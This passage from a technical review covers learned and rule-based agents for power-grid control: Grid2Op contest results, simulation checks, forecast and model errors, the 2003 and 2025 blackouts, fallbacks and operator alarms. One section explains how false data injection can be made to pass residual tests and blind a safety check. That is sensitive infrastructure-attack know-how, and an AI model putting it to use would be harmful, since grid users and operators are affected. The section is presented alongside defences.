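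| Place | Robustness track, 36 substations | Adaptability track, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.26 (Baidu, learned) | 51.06 (Baidu, learned) |
| 2 | 46.89 (Huawei, learned) | 49.32 (Huawei, list search) |
| 3 | 44.62 (State Grid of China, learned) | 49.26 (State Grid of China, learned) |
| 4 | 43.16 (Geirina, learned) | 42.70 (Geirina, learned) |
| 5 | 41.38 (tlEEmCES, list search) | 28.02 (TonyS, learned) |

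The two list searches used no neural network. Huawei's search simulated an ordered list of 200 topology actions and finished only 1.74 points behind Baidu's learned agent. Marot and colleagues conclude that results like this limit how much of the performance can be credited to machine learning. They call validating actions through simulation a "must-have", but they think the best teams stood out by finding a robust set of actions beforehand and learning to plan sequences of actions.

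Baidu won the robustness track by more than 12 points. Some of that lead may come from redispatch, which Baidu's agent used and Huawei's did not. Baidu's own progress is better evidence that learning helped. Halfway through the contest, its agent was stuck at about 45 points, as were the other leading teams' agents. Ten days before the end, the team introduced a new training method and gained about 10 points.

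The new method was an evolutionary one, which makes random changes to the network's weights and moves towards the changes that improve the result. This suits an agent with a check because the method needs only the final result. The network proposes a set of actions and the simulator picks one. Dogoulis and Cordy note that this selection step is not differentiable, so ordinary training cannot pass gradients through it. An evolutionary method can still train the network to propose sets from which the simulator will pick well.

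Learning also improved Huawei's robustness entry, by roughly 5 to 10 points over the search it started from. That search, over about 200 actions, scored 40 to 45. A network trained to imitate the search scored about 40, and reinforcement learning then raised that to nearly 50.

These scores come from single runs, though, and luck affects them a great deal. When Lehna and colleagues later ran one learned agent on the robustness track's 24 test weeks with 30 different random seeds, its score ranged from 41.8 to 58.7. If other agents vary as much, the 1.74-point gap between first and second place on the adaptability track is very weak evidence that the winner was better. Baidu's 59.26 on the robustness track is harder to attribute to luck, since it is higher than the best of those 30 runs. Marot and colleagues also report that the leading teams, with one exception, kept the same order and similar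 scores on two separate sets of test weeks.

### Thirty runs of each agent

Lehna and colleagues designed their study to compare rules with learning more carefully. They started from Huawei's robustness entry and improved its rule-based search in two steps. They then trained a new network with the same improvements, and ran every agent on the 24 weeks with all 30 seeds:

| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation | Gain over the row above |
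|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| RTE's expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 | 26.45 |
| Greedy search over 208 actions | 38.44 | 4.19 | 11.99 |
| The same, with 300 N-1 actions added | 41.88 | 4.11 | 3.44 |
| The same, with return to the reference topology | 48.90 | 4.67 | 7.02 |
| Learned agent with the same aids | 49.12 | 4.08 | 0.22 |

The two rule-based improvements together added more than 10 points, and the network added 0.22. The difference between the agents with and without the network was not statistically significant (p = 0.85). Its standard error is about 1.1 points, so the network's true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 2.5. Even the top of that range is well below the 7 points gained by returning substations to their normal layout.

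The learned agent in the last row also simulates its actions, trying them in the order the network ranks them until one passes. All the agents built on Huawei's design also reconnect lines automatically. Lehna and colleagues conclude that reconnection and simulation account for a large part of the score. This is plausible, but they did not test the network without those two features.

Huawei's original learned agent is missing from the table because it did poorly on all 30 seeds under a newer version of Grid2Op. The team's greedy search, which had scored 44.69 in the contest's online test, still worked under the new version. The comparison is therefore with one retrained network, limited to topology actions and line reconnections. It does not rule out a larger benefit from better training, which Baidu's late jump suggests is possible.

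The network did make the agent faster. It ranked all 508 actions together, so the learned agent usually found an acceptable action sooner than the rule-based agent, which worked through its lists in a fixed order. The learned agent may also have switched less often. In one July week that both agents survived, the rule-based agent kept changing layouts towards the end, probably because the highest loading hovered around its activation threshold, while the learned agent stayed closer to the reference topology. This is only one week, but frequent switching would be a drawback in a real substation.

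### Agents that do not simulate

A network can run a small grid without simulating its actions. van der Sar and colleagues identify one competition agent that did so, a joint winner in 2019, when the grid had 14 substations and no opponent. Their own experiments on a 14-substation grid measure what simulation is worth there. The greedy agent simulates all 133 actions on its list whenever a line passes 95% of its limit. The basic PPO agent relies on its network to choose the action, with a simulation only for the rule that reconnects lines. Each episode lasts four weeks:

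| Agent | Episodes completed, no opponent | Steps survived, no opponent | Steps survived, opponent | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 0% | 20.9% | 1.9% | under 0.1 ms |
| Basic PPO | 78.6% | 87.3% | 5.7% | 2 ms |
| Combined PPO | 94.0% | 96.9% | 8.6% | 3–4 ms |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 9.0% | about 370 ms |

For the column with an opponent, the researchers trained the PPO agents against the opponent. None of the agents completed an episode there.

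The combined agent used the best settings from the separate experiments, including a higher activation threshold and rules for switching lines and returning to the reference topology. It still did not beat the greedy agent, which had only the reconnection rule. One variant, which kept the basic agent's inputs instead of receiving only line loadings, completed 97.8% of episodes. Learning came close to the greedy agent's exhaustive search and took less than a hundredth of the time per decision, but the greedy agent's 370 milliseconds is already fast enough for a grid that allows five minutes per step.

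The results with the opponent are weak evidence about which approach is better, because the agents survived so briefly. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with a less destructive opponent. The greedy agent is slightly ahead so far, and it survives for 9.9% of steps when it uses the same nine-action list as the combined agent.

Two other studies on small grids show how much learned agents gain from rules. Marchesini and colleagues trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms on a 14-substation grid. Without rules, only PPO learned a good policy. DQN and SAC also performed well once the researchers added rules for staying idle on a quiet grid and reconnecting lines.

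In tests by Zetto and colleagues, a plain PPO agent choosing topology actions survived 40.3% of the steps. A tuned version with supporting rules and a modified reward survived 91.8%. The gain cannot be credited to the rules alone, because the tuning changed too, but Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not sufficient. Their tree search without a learned guide survived 89.5% at its best, close to the tuned PPO agent.

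De Jong and colleagues made the best direct measurement so far of what a check adds to a trained network, finding a gain of about three percentage points in days completed. This is useful, but the network already accounted for most of the performance. The gain would probably be larger on a bigger grid, where a network can make more kinds of mistakes.

### Does learning only buy speed?

One reading of these results is that the agents choose good actions because of simulation, and the neural network lets them choose faster. Dogoulis and Cordy's 36-substation results fit this reading well, since their learned ranking performed nearly as well as exhaustive simulation in a small fraction of the time.

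*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar speedup on the 14-substation grid. Its system has one small learned agent for each power line and a manager that decides which of them acts. The system took 0.19 seconds per decision, against 2.56 seconds for RTE's expert system. But the paper compares survival only with doing nothing, so it is unclear whether the faster system performs worse than the expert system. It still simulates one step ahead to narrow down its actions.

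The other reading is that the tests favour search, because the grids are small or because someone has already prepared a short list of good actions. The size of the grid cannot be the whole explanation. According to van der Sar and colleagues, agents that did not learn how to choose actions also did well in later contests on larger grids:

- In 2021, on the 36-substation grid, the runner-up searched greedily through Huawei's list of 208 actions. It used a neural network only to help decide when to raise an alarm.
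- In 2022, on the 118-substation grid, the runner-up searched 314 topology actions and used an optimisation program for generation. The team had also tried reinforcement learning, without getting better results.
- The third-placed team in 2022 picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch, and simulated them to find the one that lowered the highest loading most.

Learned agents won all three contests from 2021 to 2023, but search methods without a learned agent also finished in the top three. The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in 2026 also has no learned agent, and it completed most of its test weeks.

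The list of actions matters more. Van der Sar and colleagues tested the greedy and basic PPO agents with four lists, without an opponent:

| Actions on the list | Greedy: episodes completed | PPO: episodes completed | Greedy: time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 74.6% | 488 ms |
| 133 | 100% | 78.6% | 370 ms |
| 73 | 98% | 53.6% | 210 ms |
| 9 | 19% | 27.0% | 32 ms |

Cutting the list to nine actions removed most of the benefit of search, which can only find remedies that are on the list. The learned agent then moved slightly ahead.

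A good list, such as Huawei's, also takes a lot of computation to make. Dogoulis and Cordy used LJN, the adapted 2023 winner, only on the 118-substation grid because using it on another grid would have required a huge computation to generate a new list. A rule that needs little computation at run time therefore often depends on a very large search done beforehand. Many learned agents also depend on search, because they train on actions from these lists or on decisions made by a search. When Fabrizio and colleagues trained their system without demonstrations from the expert system, its average survival on ten test episodes fell from 6,114 steps to 1,878.

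### A network that beats its teacher

The strongest evidence that learning can improve the choice of action comes from the 118-substation grid. Hassouna and colleagues trained networks to imitate a greedy search over 2,030 actions, without reinforcement learning, and the best network clearly outperformed the search.

The improvement came from what the networks learned to imitate. The usual method gives the network a "hard" label, which marks the search's chosen action as right and every other action as wrong. But the search simulates every action, and hard labels throw most of that information away. Hassouna and colleagues instead gave each action a "soft" label proportional to

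exp((1 − ρ̂(a)) / 0.01)

where ρ̂(a) is the highest simulated loading after action a. Suppose three actions lead to loadings of 0.85, 0.86 and 0.95. A hard label gives the first action 100% and the others nothing. The soft labels are about 73%, 27% and almost zero, so the network learns that the second action is nearly as good as the first.

They tested each agent on 52 weeks with 20 random seeds:

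| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Greedy search, all 2,030 actions | 37.91 |
| Ordinary network, hard labels | 37.54 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.28 |
| Ordinary network, soft labels | 40.73 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.84 |

All four networks used the same list of actions and the same simulation check, so neither can explain the 5.6-point gap between the two graph networks. Training on soft labels probably helps a network learn which actions work across many similar states. Such an action may be slightly worse than the greedy choice for the next five minutes but leave the grid in a better position afterwards. Dorfer and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their network's shortlist also beat an exhaustive one-step search on this grid.

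Learning therefore improves more than speed. The soft-label agent scores higher than the greedy search, even though it simulates fewer actions whenever its network ranks a good one near the top. But the greedy search is a fairly weak baseline, because it looks only one step ahead and ignores possible outages. In Lehna and colleagues' study, a similar search gained 10 points from better rules and caught up with the learned agent. Hassouna and colleagues did not give their greedy search a list of N-1 actions, so part of the network's lead might disappear against a stronger rule-based agent.

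On a large grid, speed can also improve decisions. If a network ranks actions well, the agent has to test only the top few, so it has time to simulate each one with each line lost in turn. An exhaustive search would have too many actions to check this strictly.

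## When the simulator is wrong

A faster agent has time for a stricter check, but the check protects the grid only if the grid behaves as the simulator predicted. The simulator uses a record of the grid's layout, measurements of its current state, a forecast for the next few minutes and a list of line ratings. Any of these can be wrong, and the simulator's equations leave out some of what happens on a real grid.

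In the triangle of three buses, moving 15 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 3 passed the check with a predicted ρ of 0.947 on line 1–3. The table shows what the action would really lead to if the simulation contained a single error. (Mvar is the unit of reactive power.)

| How the real grid differs from the simulated one | Highest ρ after the action |
|---|---|
| Demand at bus 3 is 10 MW above the forecast | 1.02 |
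| Hot weather has cut the limit of line 1–3 from 95 to 88 MW | 1.02 |
| Line 1–3 also carries 30 Mvar, at 3% below nominal voltage | 1.03 |
| Line 1–2 is open, but the record shows it in service | 1.42 |
| Line 1–3 trips just after the check | 1.69 |

A safety margin can cover a modest error in demand, ratings or reactive power, but an unrecorded or sudden outage changes the flows by more than any usable margin could cover.

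### Setting the margin

Suppose the predicted loading of a line is never wrong by more than ε. The real loading is then at most ρ̂ + ε, so the check can guarantee that the line stays within its limit by accepting an action only if

ρ̂ ≤ 1 − ε

In the triangle, two thirds of any extra power sent from bus 1 to bus 3 flows over line 1–3. A demand error of 10 MW therefore adds 6.7 MW to the line, or 0.07 of its limit, and raises its loading from the predicted 0.947 to 1.018. To cover this error, the check needs a threshold of 0.93, which rejects the 15 MW shift. A shift of 17.5 MW would pass, so the margin requires 2.5 MW of extra redispatch.

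The same demand error adds only 3.3 MW to line 2–3, or 0.04 of its limit. A single threshold for the whole grid has to be low enough for the line with the largest error, so setting one for each line wastes less capacity. Uncertainty about a line's limit adds to the margin. If the true limit could be lower than the recorded one by up to a fraction δ, the threshold becomes 1 − δ − ε. With δ at 5%, the threshold falls to 0.88 and the generators have to shift about 25 MW.

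The 0.98 threshold in Malik's shield would cover a demand error of less than 3 MW in the triangle. Malik gives no measured error to justify the threshold.

Forecast errors affect the relative test less, because it compares an action with do-nothing. If demand is 10 MW above the forecast, do-nothing leads to a loading of 1.12 instead of 1.05, and the 15 MW shift leads to 1.02 instead of 0.95. Both predictions are wrong by the same amount, so the comparison is still correct. The errors cancel less well for a topology action. With line 1–2 open, all the extra power would flow through line 1–3, so the same forecast error would raise its loading by 0.11 instead of 0.07.

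### When the error has no hard limit

Nobody can name the largest possible error in a wind forecast. A designer can instead choose how often the check may be wrong. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the threshold is 1 − zσ, where z depends on the confidence required. Suppose the demand forecast for bus 3 has a standard error of 5 MW, which is 0.035 of the limit of line 1–3:

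| Confidence for each check | Threshold | Result for the 15 MW shift (0.947) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.955 | passes |
| 95% | 0.942 | fails |
| 99.9% | 0.892 | fails |

If the check requires 95% confidence that an action won't overload a line, and 100 actions in a week pass exactly at that threshold, about five would overload the line. That may be tolerable, because the agent can usually try again before the line trips. A designer could reasonably accept a higher risk of a mild overload than of cutting a town off from the main grid.

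Large errors are often more common than a normal distribution predicts. A bank of cloud, for example, reduces the output of every solar farm in a region at once. The designer can avoid assuming a normal distribution by logging the difference between predicted and measured loading at every step. If the next error comes from the same conditions as 999 logged ones, the chance that it exceeds all of them is one in 1,000. But 999 five-minute steps cover only three and a half days, so most of the errors come from one spell of weather and few come from a stressed grid. A useful log has to cover different seasons and include enough steps with heavy loading.

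When an agent chooses the action with the lowest predicted loading from many candidates, that prediction tends to be too low. Suppose ten actions would all lead to a true loading of 0.97, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 0.94 on average, and the agent will pick that action because its error happens to be favourable. This matters most when the errors differ between actions, as they do with a neural network that predicts loadings. An error in the demand forecast matters less here because it affects most candidates in a similar way.

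The stress tests in Grid2Op's planning guide are a practical substitute for a formula. But the amount by which they increase demand and generation has to be based on measured forecast errors, or the test is as arbitrary as a fixed threshold.

### Measurements and small generators

On a real grid, the simulation starts from the output of a state estimator. Meters have errors, and their readings rarely agree exactly. The estimator looks for the state x (the voltages and angles at every bus) that fits all the readings best, usually by minimising

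Σ (z_i − h_i(x))² / σ_i²

Here z_i is a reading, h_i(x) is what the meter would read in state x, and σ_i is the meter's typical error.

Suppose the true flows in the triangle are 100 MW on line 1–3 and 50 MW on each of the other lines, but the meter on line 1–3 reads 103. In the DC approximation, the flow on line 1–3 must equal the sum of the other two. The estimator chooses the flows closest to the readings that satisfy this rule, which are 102, 51 and 51 MW. This reduces the error on line 1–3 from 3 MW to 2, or about 0.02 of the line's limit. The difference between a reading and its estimate is called the residual, and a large residual is a sign of a faulty meter.

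The estimator cannot correct for equipment that sends no readings. On 28 April 2025, eleven minutes before a blackout in Spain and Portugal, demand on Spain's transmission grid rose unexpectedly by about 845 MW. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's account, attributes nearly 700 MW of this to small generators, including rooftop solar panels, that had cut their output or disconnected. Each had a capacity below 1 MW, and the operator could not observe them. A similar loss of generation in the final minute added another 434 MW. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand in the blackout, so the 845 MW rise was about 3% of national demand.

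### Wrong line records and ratings: the 2003 blackout

If the record of a line's status is wrong, the simulator solves the equations for the wrong grid. An error of this kind contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force described the events in its 2004 final report.

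MISO, which coordinated reliability across much of the American Midwest, normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and used the result for contingency analysis. Shortly after noon, the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because its model still showed an Indiana line in service after the line had gone out. An analyst corrected the record and got a good solution by about 13:00. He had switched off the estimator's automatic trigger while working on the problem and forgot to switch it back on.

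MISO staff noticed at about 14:40. By then, a line in southern Ohio had also tripped, and the model did not show that either, so the estimator failed again. An operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service. They learned that it had tripped when they called PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, at about 15:29. The software was running automatically again at 16:04, two minutes before the final cascade began.

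Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees and tripped between 15:05 and 15:41. They were carrying about 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings. The ratings assumed clear ground under the lines, but the utility, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow too tall. A check based on ρ would have passed the line at 44% with any sensible safety margin.

The missing contingency analysis mattered a great deal. A working one would not have predicted the first line trip, but it could have helped afterward, because it does not depend on why a line might fail. The investigators' simulations showed that the grid was no longer N-1 secure after that trip, with about an hour left before the final cascade.

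A shield's simplest defence against a wrong record is to compare each prediction with the next measurement. If the agent shifts 15 MW in the triangle and the meter then shows ρ = 1.42 instead of the predicted 0.947, a line is probably missing from the model. The comparison needs no extra power flow calculation. It comes one step too late to prevent the first mistake, but it can stop the shield from relying on the same wrong model again.

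A correct record can also go out of date while the check is running. The shield should read the breaker positions again just before it acts, and cancel the action if anything has changed. This shortens, but does not eliminate, the time in which an outage can go unnoticed.

### What the DC approximation leaves out

*Design and implementation of an environment* lists three simplifying assumptions behind DC power flow: lines lose no power, every voltage is close to its nominal value, and the voltage angles at the two ends of a line are almost the same.

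The DC calculation assumes that angle differences are small, so it replaces the sine of each difference with the difference itself. This overstates the flow by 0.5% for a difference of 10 degrees and by 4.7% for 30 degrees. Generation and demand fix the total power crossing the grid, but the DC calculation may divide that power wrongly between parallel paths.

Ignoring reactive power always makes a line's loading look lower than it is. A line that carries 90 MW and 30 Mvar has an apparent power of √(90² + 30²) = 94.9 MVA, so it uses nearly all of a 95 MVA limit. The DC calculation includes only the 90 MW. Low voltage makes the error larger, because the line then needs more current to carry the same power. A margin that assumes errors are as likely to be positive as negative would be too small. The designer can estimate the average difference between DC and AC results and correct for it, or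 simulate the final action in AC.

### The Iberian blackout

An AC calculation still describes a grid that has settled into a steady state. The blackout on 28 April 2025 developed partly through effects that no steady-state calculation includes. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes it as Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage and attributes it to a combination of factors.

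| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Voltages and power flows begin to swing at 0.6 cycles per second |
| 12:19 | A slower swing begins, at 0.2 cycles per second |
| 12:22 | Voltage starts to rise across Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of generation trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

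Swings like these, called oscillations, occur when generators in different places speed up and slow down against each other or when a plant's controls malfunction. To damp them, the operators reconnected lines and reduced exports to France and Portugal. Both measures left each line carrying less power, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage.

A check based only on line loading (ρ) would have counted these measures as improvements, because they reduced it. A DC calculation would not have shown the rise in voltage either. An AC power flow could have shown it, but only if the generators in the model behaved like the real ones.

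When Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, presented its findings, it explained that its daily studies had always assumed that every plant would meet its obligations, but not all of them did. Many of Spain's renewable plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. If such a plant cuts its output from 100 to 50 MW, it also absorbs half as much reactive power, just when the grid may need it to absorb more. A good model can include this rule, but according to Red Eléctrica, these plants missed their power factor requirement in about 22% of cases, and several conventional plants did not absorb the reactive power that the operator expected of them.

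The trade publication Enlit reports that ENTSO-E's investigation found similar mismatches before the day of the blackout. Comparing predicted with measured reactive power might therefore have exposed the bad assumption earlier.

#### Trips that the model does not contain

The first large trip shows another limit of steady-state studies. Before the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on the 400 kV grid there was below 418 kV, well within Spain's 435 kV limit. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was too high on the other side of the transformer, in the 220 kV network that collected power from the plants, and it considers the disconnection improper.

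Transformers like this one have tap changers, which adjust the ratio between the two voltages in small steps. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) explains that a tap changer typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before its first step so that it doesn't react to every brief change. On the day of the blackout, the voltage at some points rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. A typical steady-state study assumes that the tap changers have finished adjusting, so it could have shown acceptable voltages on both sides of the transformer. On the real grid, protection may have disconnected the plants before the tap changer moved.

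Each trip removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada trip. A shield that acts every five minutes would probably not have acted in that time, so any useful action had to come earlier.

Red Eléctrica argues that the blackout went far beyond the N-1 rule, and it counts failures up to N-12. That count is a poor guide to how unlikely the event was, because many of the failures were not independent. Rising voltage after one trip helped cause the next. A standard contingency study would miss this chain if it removed one plant and assumed the others stayed connected. A better study would include each plant's protection settings, but ENTSO-E found that many of those settings differed from the requirements.

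#### Oscillations and a fallback that made things worse

A steady-state model does not represent time, so it cannot show an oscillation or how quickly one dies away. Engineers measure this decay with a damping ratio, which they generally want above 5%. Red Eléctrica says the damping of the slower oscillation fell from 20% to 5% at 12:03. EPRI, using measurements from 74 points on the grid, put the damping at or below 1% in four periods that morning, including one around 12:04. Specialists disagreed about how close the grid was to instability even though they had the recordings.

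Some operators run a separate small-signal stability study, which tests whether small disturbances die out. Studying oscillations alone would not have been enough before the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) identifies the direct cause as overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability. The measures against the oscillations raised the voltage, so a check needed to test their effect on both the oscillations and the voltage.

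The grid's emergency fallback also made the problem worse. As generators disconnected, the frequency fell, and automatic equipment cut off pumps and customers to restore the balance, as it usually does when generation falls short. But disconnecting demand also raises the voltage, and the grid's voltage was already too high. A shield's designer should therefore test each fallback against more than one kind of emergency.

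#### What the evidence supports

The accounts come from parties with different interests. Red Eléctrica, which ran the grid, emphasises generators' failures. Iberdrola and Endesa own power plants and paid for EPRI's review, which gives more weight to the operator's planning. The review notes, for example, that one of two generators assigned to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable the night before and the operator did not schedule a replacement. ENTSO-E's panel found problems on both sides.

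EPRI notes that the public reports do not document which simulation tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. The blackout is good evidence of what steady-state studies leave out, but without those records it does not show that a particular tool gave a wrong answer. Operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, and EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace tools that run only every five or ten minutes.

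The August 2023 blackout in Brazil is a clearer case of a wrong model. EPRI reports that the operator was unaware of the risk because its decision tools modeled wind and solar plants inaccurately. One line tripped, nearby lines followed, and about 30 million people lost power. After a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid owner went door to door to collect records from thousands of solar inverters, which it used to improve its real-time models.

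### Why benchmark results flatter the check

Little of this can go wrong in Grid2Op, where the test grid moves from one steady state to the next with no oscillations or slow tap changers in between. The agent's simulator also behaves much like the test grid, as a Grid2Op tutorial notes. Grid2Op's source code copies the simulation parameters from the test environment to the simulator, and by default both use the same type of power-flow program.

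An ordinary Grid2Op agent therefore checks its actions with the right equations, reactances, ratings and rules for disconnecting lines. Malik's agents also received complete observations of the grid, so they had no state-estimation error. The main remaining differences are that the simulator relies on forecasts and that an opponent disconnects lines without warning, both of which Lehna and colleagues mention. Grid2Op's introductory tutorial also lists random faults, called hazards, which occur without warning.

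This setup is still a useful test, since forecasts and sudden outages also cause trouble on real grids. But it cannot measure how much worse a check would perform if a rating were 5% too high or a line's status were wrong. De Jong and colleagues measured a gain of about three percentage points from their check using a nearly perfect simulator. A less accurate one could reduce that gain or turn it into a loss.

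None of the Grid2Op studies discussed so far reports a test with deliberately wrong line data or ratings. In the closest case, the controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in 2026 accidentally used outdated distribution factors, but these affected only its ranking of line openings, not the AC simulation that tested them. The microgrid tests by Damare and colleagues used a separate, more detailed simulator for the system under control, but its voltages differed very little from the model's.

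A designer could test the effect of simulator errors directly in Grid2Op without much difficulty, because the source code allows the agent's simulator to use a different power-flow program from the test grid. The designer could use DC power flow for the check and AC for the test grid, or alter the ratings, reactances and line records by known amounts. For each error, the designer should count the accepted actions that cause an overload and the rejected actions that would have been harmless, then use both counts to decide how wide the margin needs to be.

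Malik acknowledges that a real deployment would need fast, reliable substitutes for the simulator's own model, or conservative approximations. Someone would have to measure the substitute's errors before choosing a threshold for it.

### Falsified measurements

The usual test for bad data relies on readings disagreeing, as they usually do when errors are random. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed how an attacker can defeat this test by choosing false readings that agree with one another.

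In the DC approximation, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, e is the meter error and the matrix H describes the grid's layout and reactances. The attacker picks any change in state, c, and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is exactly the old residual, so a test based on residuals raises no alarm.

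Suppose 150 MW is crossing the triangle, with 100 MW on line 1–3 and 50 MW on each of the other lines. If an attacker changes only the line 1–3 reading to 90 MW, the estimator can detect the conflict because that reading no longer equals the sum of the other two. But all the readings are consistent if the attacker changes the flows to 90, 45 and 45 MW, and generation and demand to 135 MW. The shield then calculates that doing nothing leaves ρ at 0.947, when it is really 1.05, so it takes no action before protection trips the line.

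An attacker could also make a healthy line appear overloaded, causing the shield to carry out an unnecessary redispatch or switching action. The shield offers little protection against either attack, because the learned agent, the check and the fallback all read the same false state. Simulating more outages would not help, since every simulation would start from that false state.

The attack requires access to the right meters and knowledge of the grid, so protecting some of the meters can block it. In the DC version of the triangle, secure flow meters on lines 1–2 and 2–3 are enough to determine both unknown angles, so false readings elsewhere would conflict with the secure ones. On a larger grid, operators can protect a similar basic set of measurements or compare the estimate with data that arrives over a separate network. A shield can also monitor its prediction errors for sudden changes,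 although an attacker could avoid causing one by introducing the false readings gradually.

### When the simulator stops

Control-room software also fails without being attacked. NERC, which sets reliability standards in North America, requires utilities to report a complete loss of monitoring or control at a control centre if it lasts 30 minutes or more. A shield has to respond to a failure much sooner, before an overloaded line trips.

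Even software that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, or about 105 steps, and those steps may not fall at quiet times. In 2003, unrecorded line outages stopped the estimator from solving when the grid was changing and operators needed it most.

The shield must first detect the failure. Every simulation result should include the time of the measurements it used, and the shield should reject results that are too old. In 2003, MISO's estimator was idle for about an hour and a half before anyone noticed, partly because it had produced a correct result when the analyst last ran it.

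The shield then needs a fallback that does not depend on the simulator. A reasonable order is:

1. Treat a missing or late result as a veto, and alert the operators with the time of the last good solution.
2. Stop all topology actions by the learned agent and the automatic rules, because their effects depend heavily on the layout.
3. If every measured loading is well below its limit, do nothing.
4. If a line is near or above its limit, use redispatch that an earlier study has shown to relieve it under several layouts, and move in small steps.
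5. If measured loadings do not respond as expected, stop and leave the decision to the operators.

Redispatch is the safer choice here because it can work even when the record is wrong. In the triangle, moving 5 MW of generation from bus 1 to bus 3 takes 3.3 MW off line 1–3 if all lines are in service, and 5 MW if line 1–2 is open, so the shield does not need to determine which is the case. Without usable measurements, however, it cannot determine whether the line needs relief, and it should hand over control at once.

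A plan that the shield checked before the failure can also serve as a fallback, but only while the grid's layout and loadings stay close to what the plan assumed. With each step taken without a new simulation, it becomes less certain that they do.

The learned agent should wait for more than one successful simulation before it resumes control. The shield can keep the agent in shadow mode while comparing several consecutive predictions with the measured loadings. If they agree to within the margin, the shield can return control to the agent. If they don't, the simulator is running again but its model of the grid is still wrong.

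## Use in control rooms

When every automatic option fails, the last fallback is a human operator. Operators can phone a neighbouring control room, find a remedy that isn't on any agent's list of actions, or cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest. But they need time to study the problem, and after hours of watching software that works, they may not know what has gone wrong or where. *Learning to run a power network with trust* describes the 2021 Learning to Run a Power Network contest, which tested whether agents could warn an operator in time.

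### How the contest scored an alarm

The contest used the 36-substation grid, 24 test weeks and an opponent that disconnected lines. At any step, an agent could raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid. The alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the grid failed. It earned the most at 35 minutes, the organisers' estimate of the notice an operator should have for a proper study. An alarm raised T minutes before a failure scored

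100 · (1 − ((T − 35) / 25)²) · F

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. (The paper prints the time term without the square, but its results fit only the squared version.)

| Best alarm before the failure | Right area | Wrong area |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes ahead | 100 | 67 |
| 25 or 45 minutes ahead | 84 | 56 |
| 15 or 55 minutes ahead | 36 | 24 |
| None in the window | −200 | −200 |

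A week without a failure scored 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

The organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" to stop it from raising an alarm at every step. Each alarm used 1 unit of the budget, which refilled at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before raising another.

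The ideal notice of a collapse is 35 minutes, but an overloaded line stays in service for only about 15 minutes. An agent that waits for an overload before giving notice can give the full 35 minutes only if its own actions delay the collapse.

### How well the alarms matched the failures

The winner, Xd_silly, searched for sequences of up to four actions and simulated the best candidates. It raised an alarm only if a line was overloaded and it found no sequence that relieved the overload. It also waited at least three steps between alarms.

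The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, relied mainly on rules that checked for overloads and lines out of service and required at least five steps between alarms. A learned model also estimated how appropriate an alarm was at that moment, and the agent could raise one if the estimate passed 70%. The agent reacted to almost any overload, so it used up its budget more often.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
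|---|---|---|
| Weeks that ended in failure | 8 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Failures with an alarm in the window | 5 | 4 |
| Of those, alarms for the right area | 1 | 0 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The row on areas follows from the scores of the individual alarms. Only one of the nine timely alarms named the right area, while random guessing would have named about three correctly. An operator who trusted these alarms would usually have looked first at the wrong part of the grid.

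Seven failures had no alarm in the window. In six of them, the agent's best alarm came only 10 minutes before the collapse, often because the opponent had just disconnected an important high-voltage line. In the seventh, SupremaciaChina raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the collapse and then ran out of alarm budget. But in two of the weeks, both agents' last alarms came close to the ideal time partly because the agents had too little budget left to raise another.

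Most alarms did not precede a failure. Xd_silly kept the grid running for a total of about 132 simulated days, so at 0.63 alarms per day it raised about 83 alarms, five of which were successful warnings. Many of the others probably came at moments of danger that the agent then survived. But an operator would have had to look into each one, and the score counted that work only through the budget.

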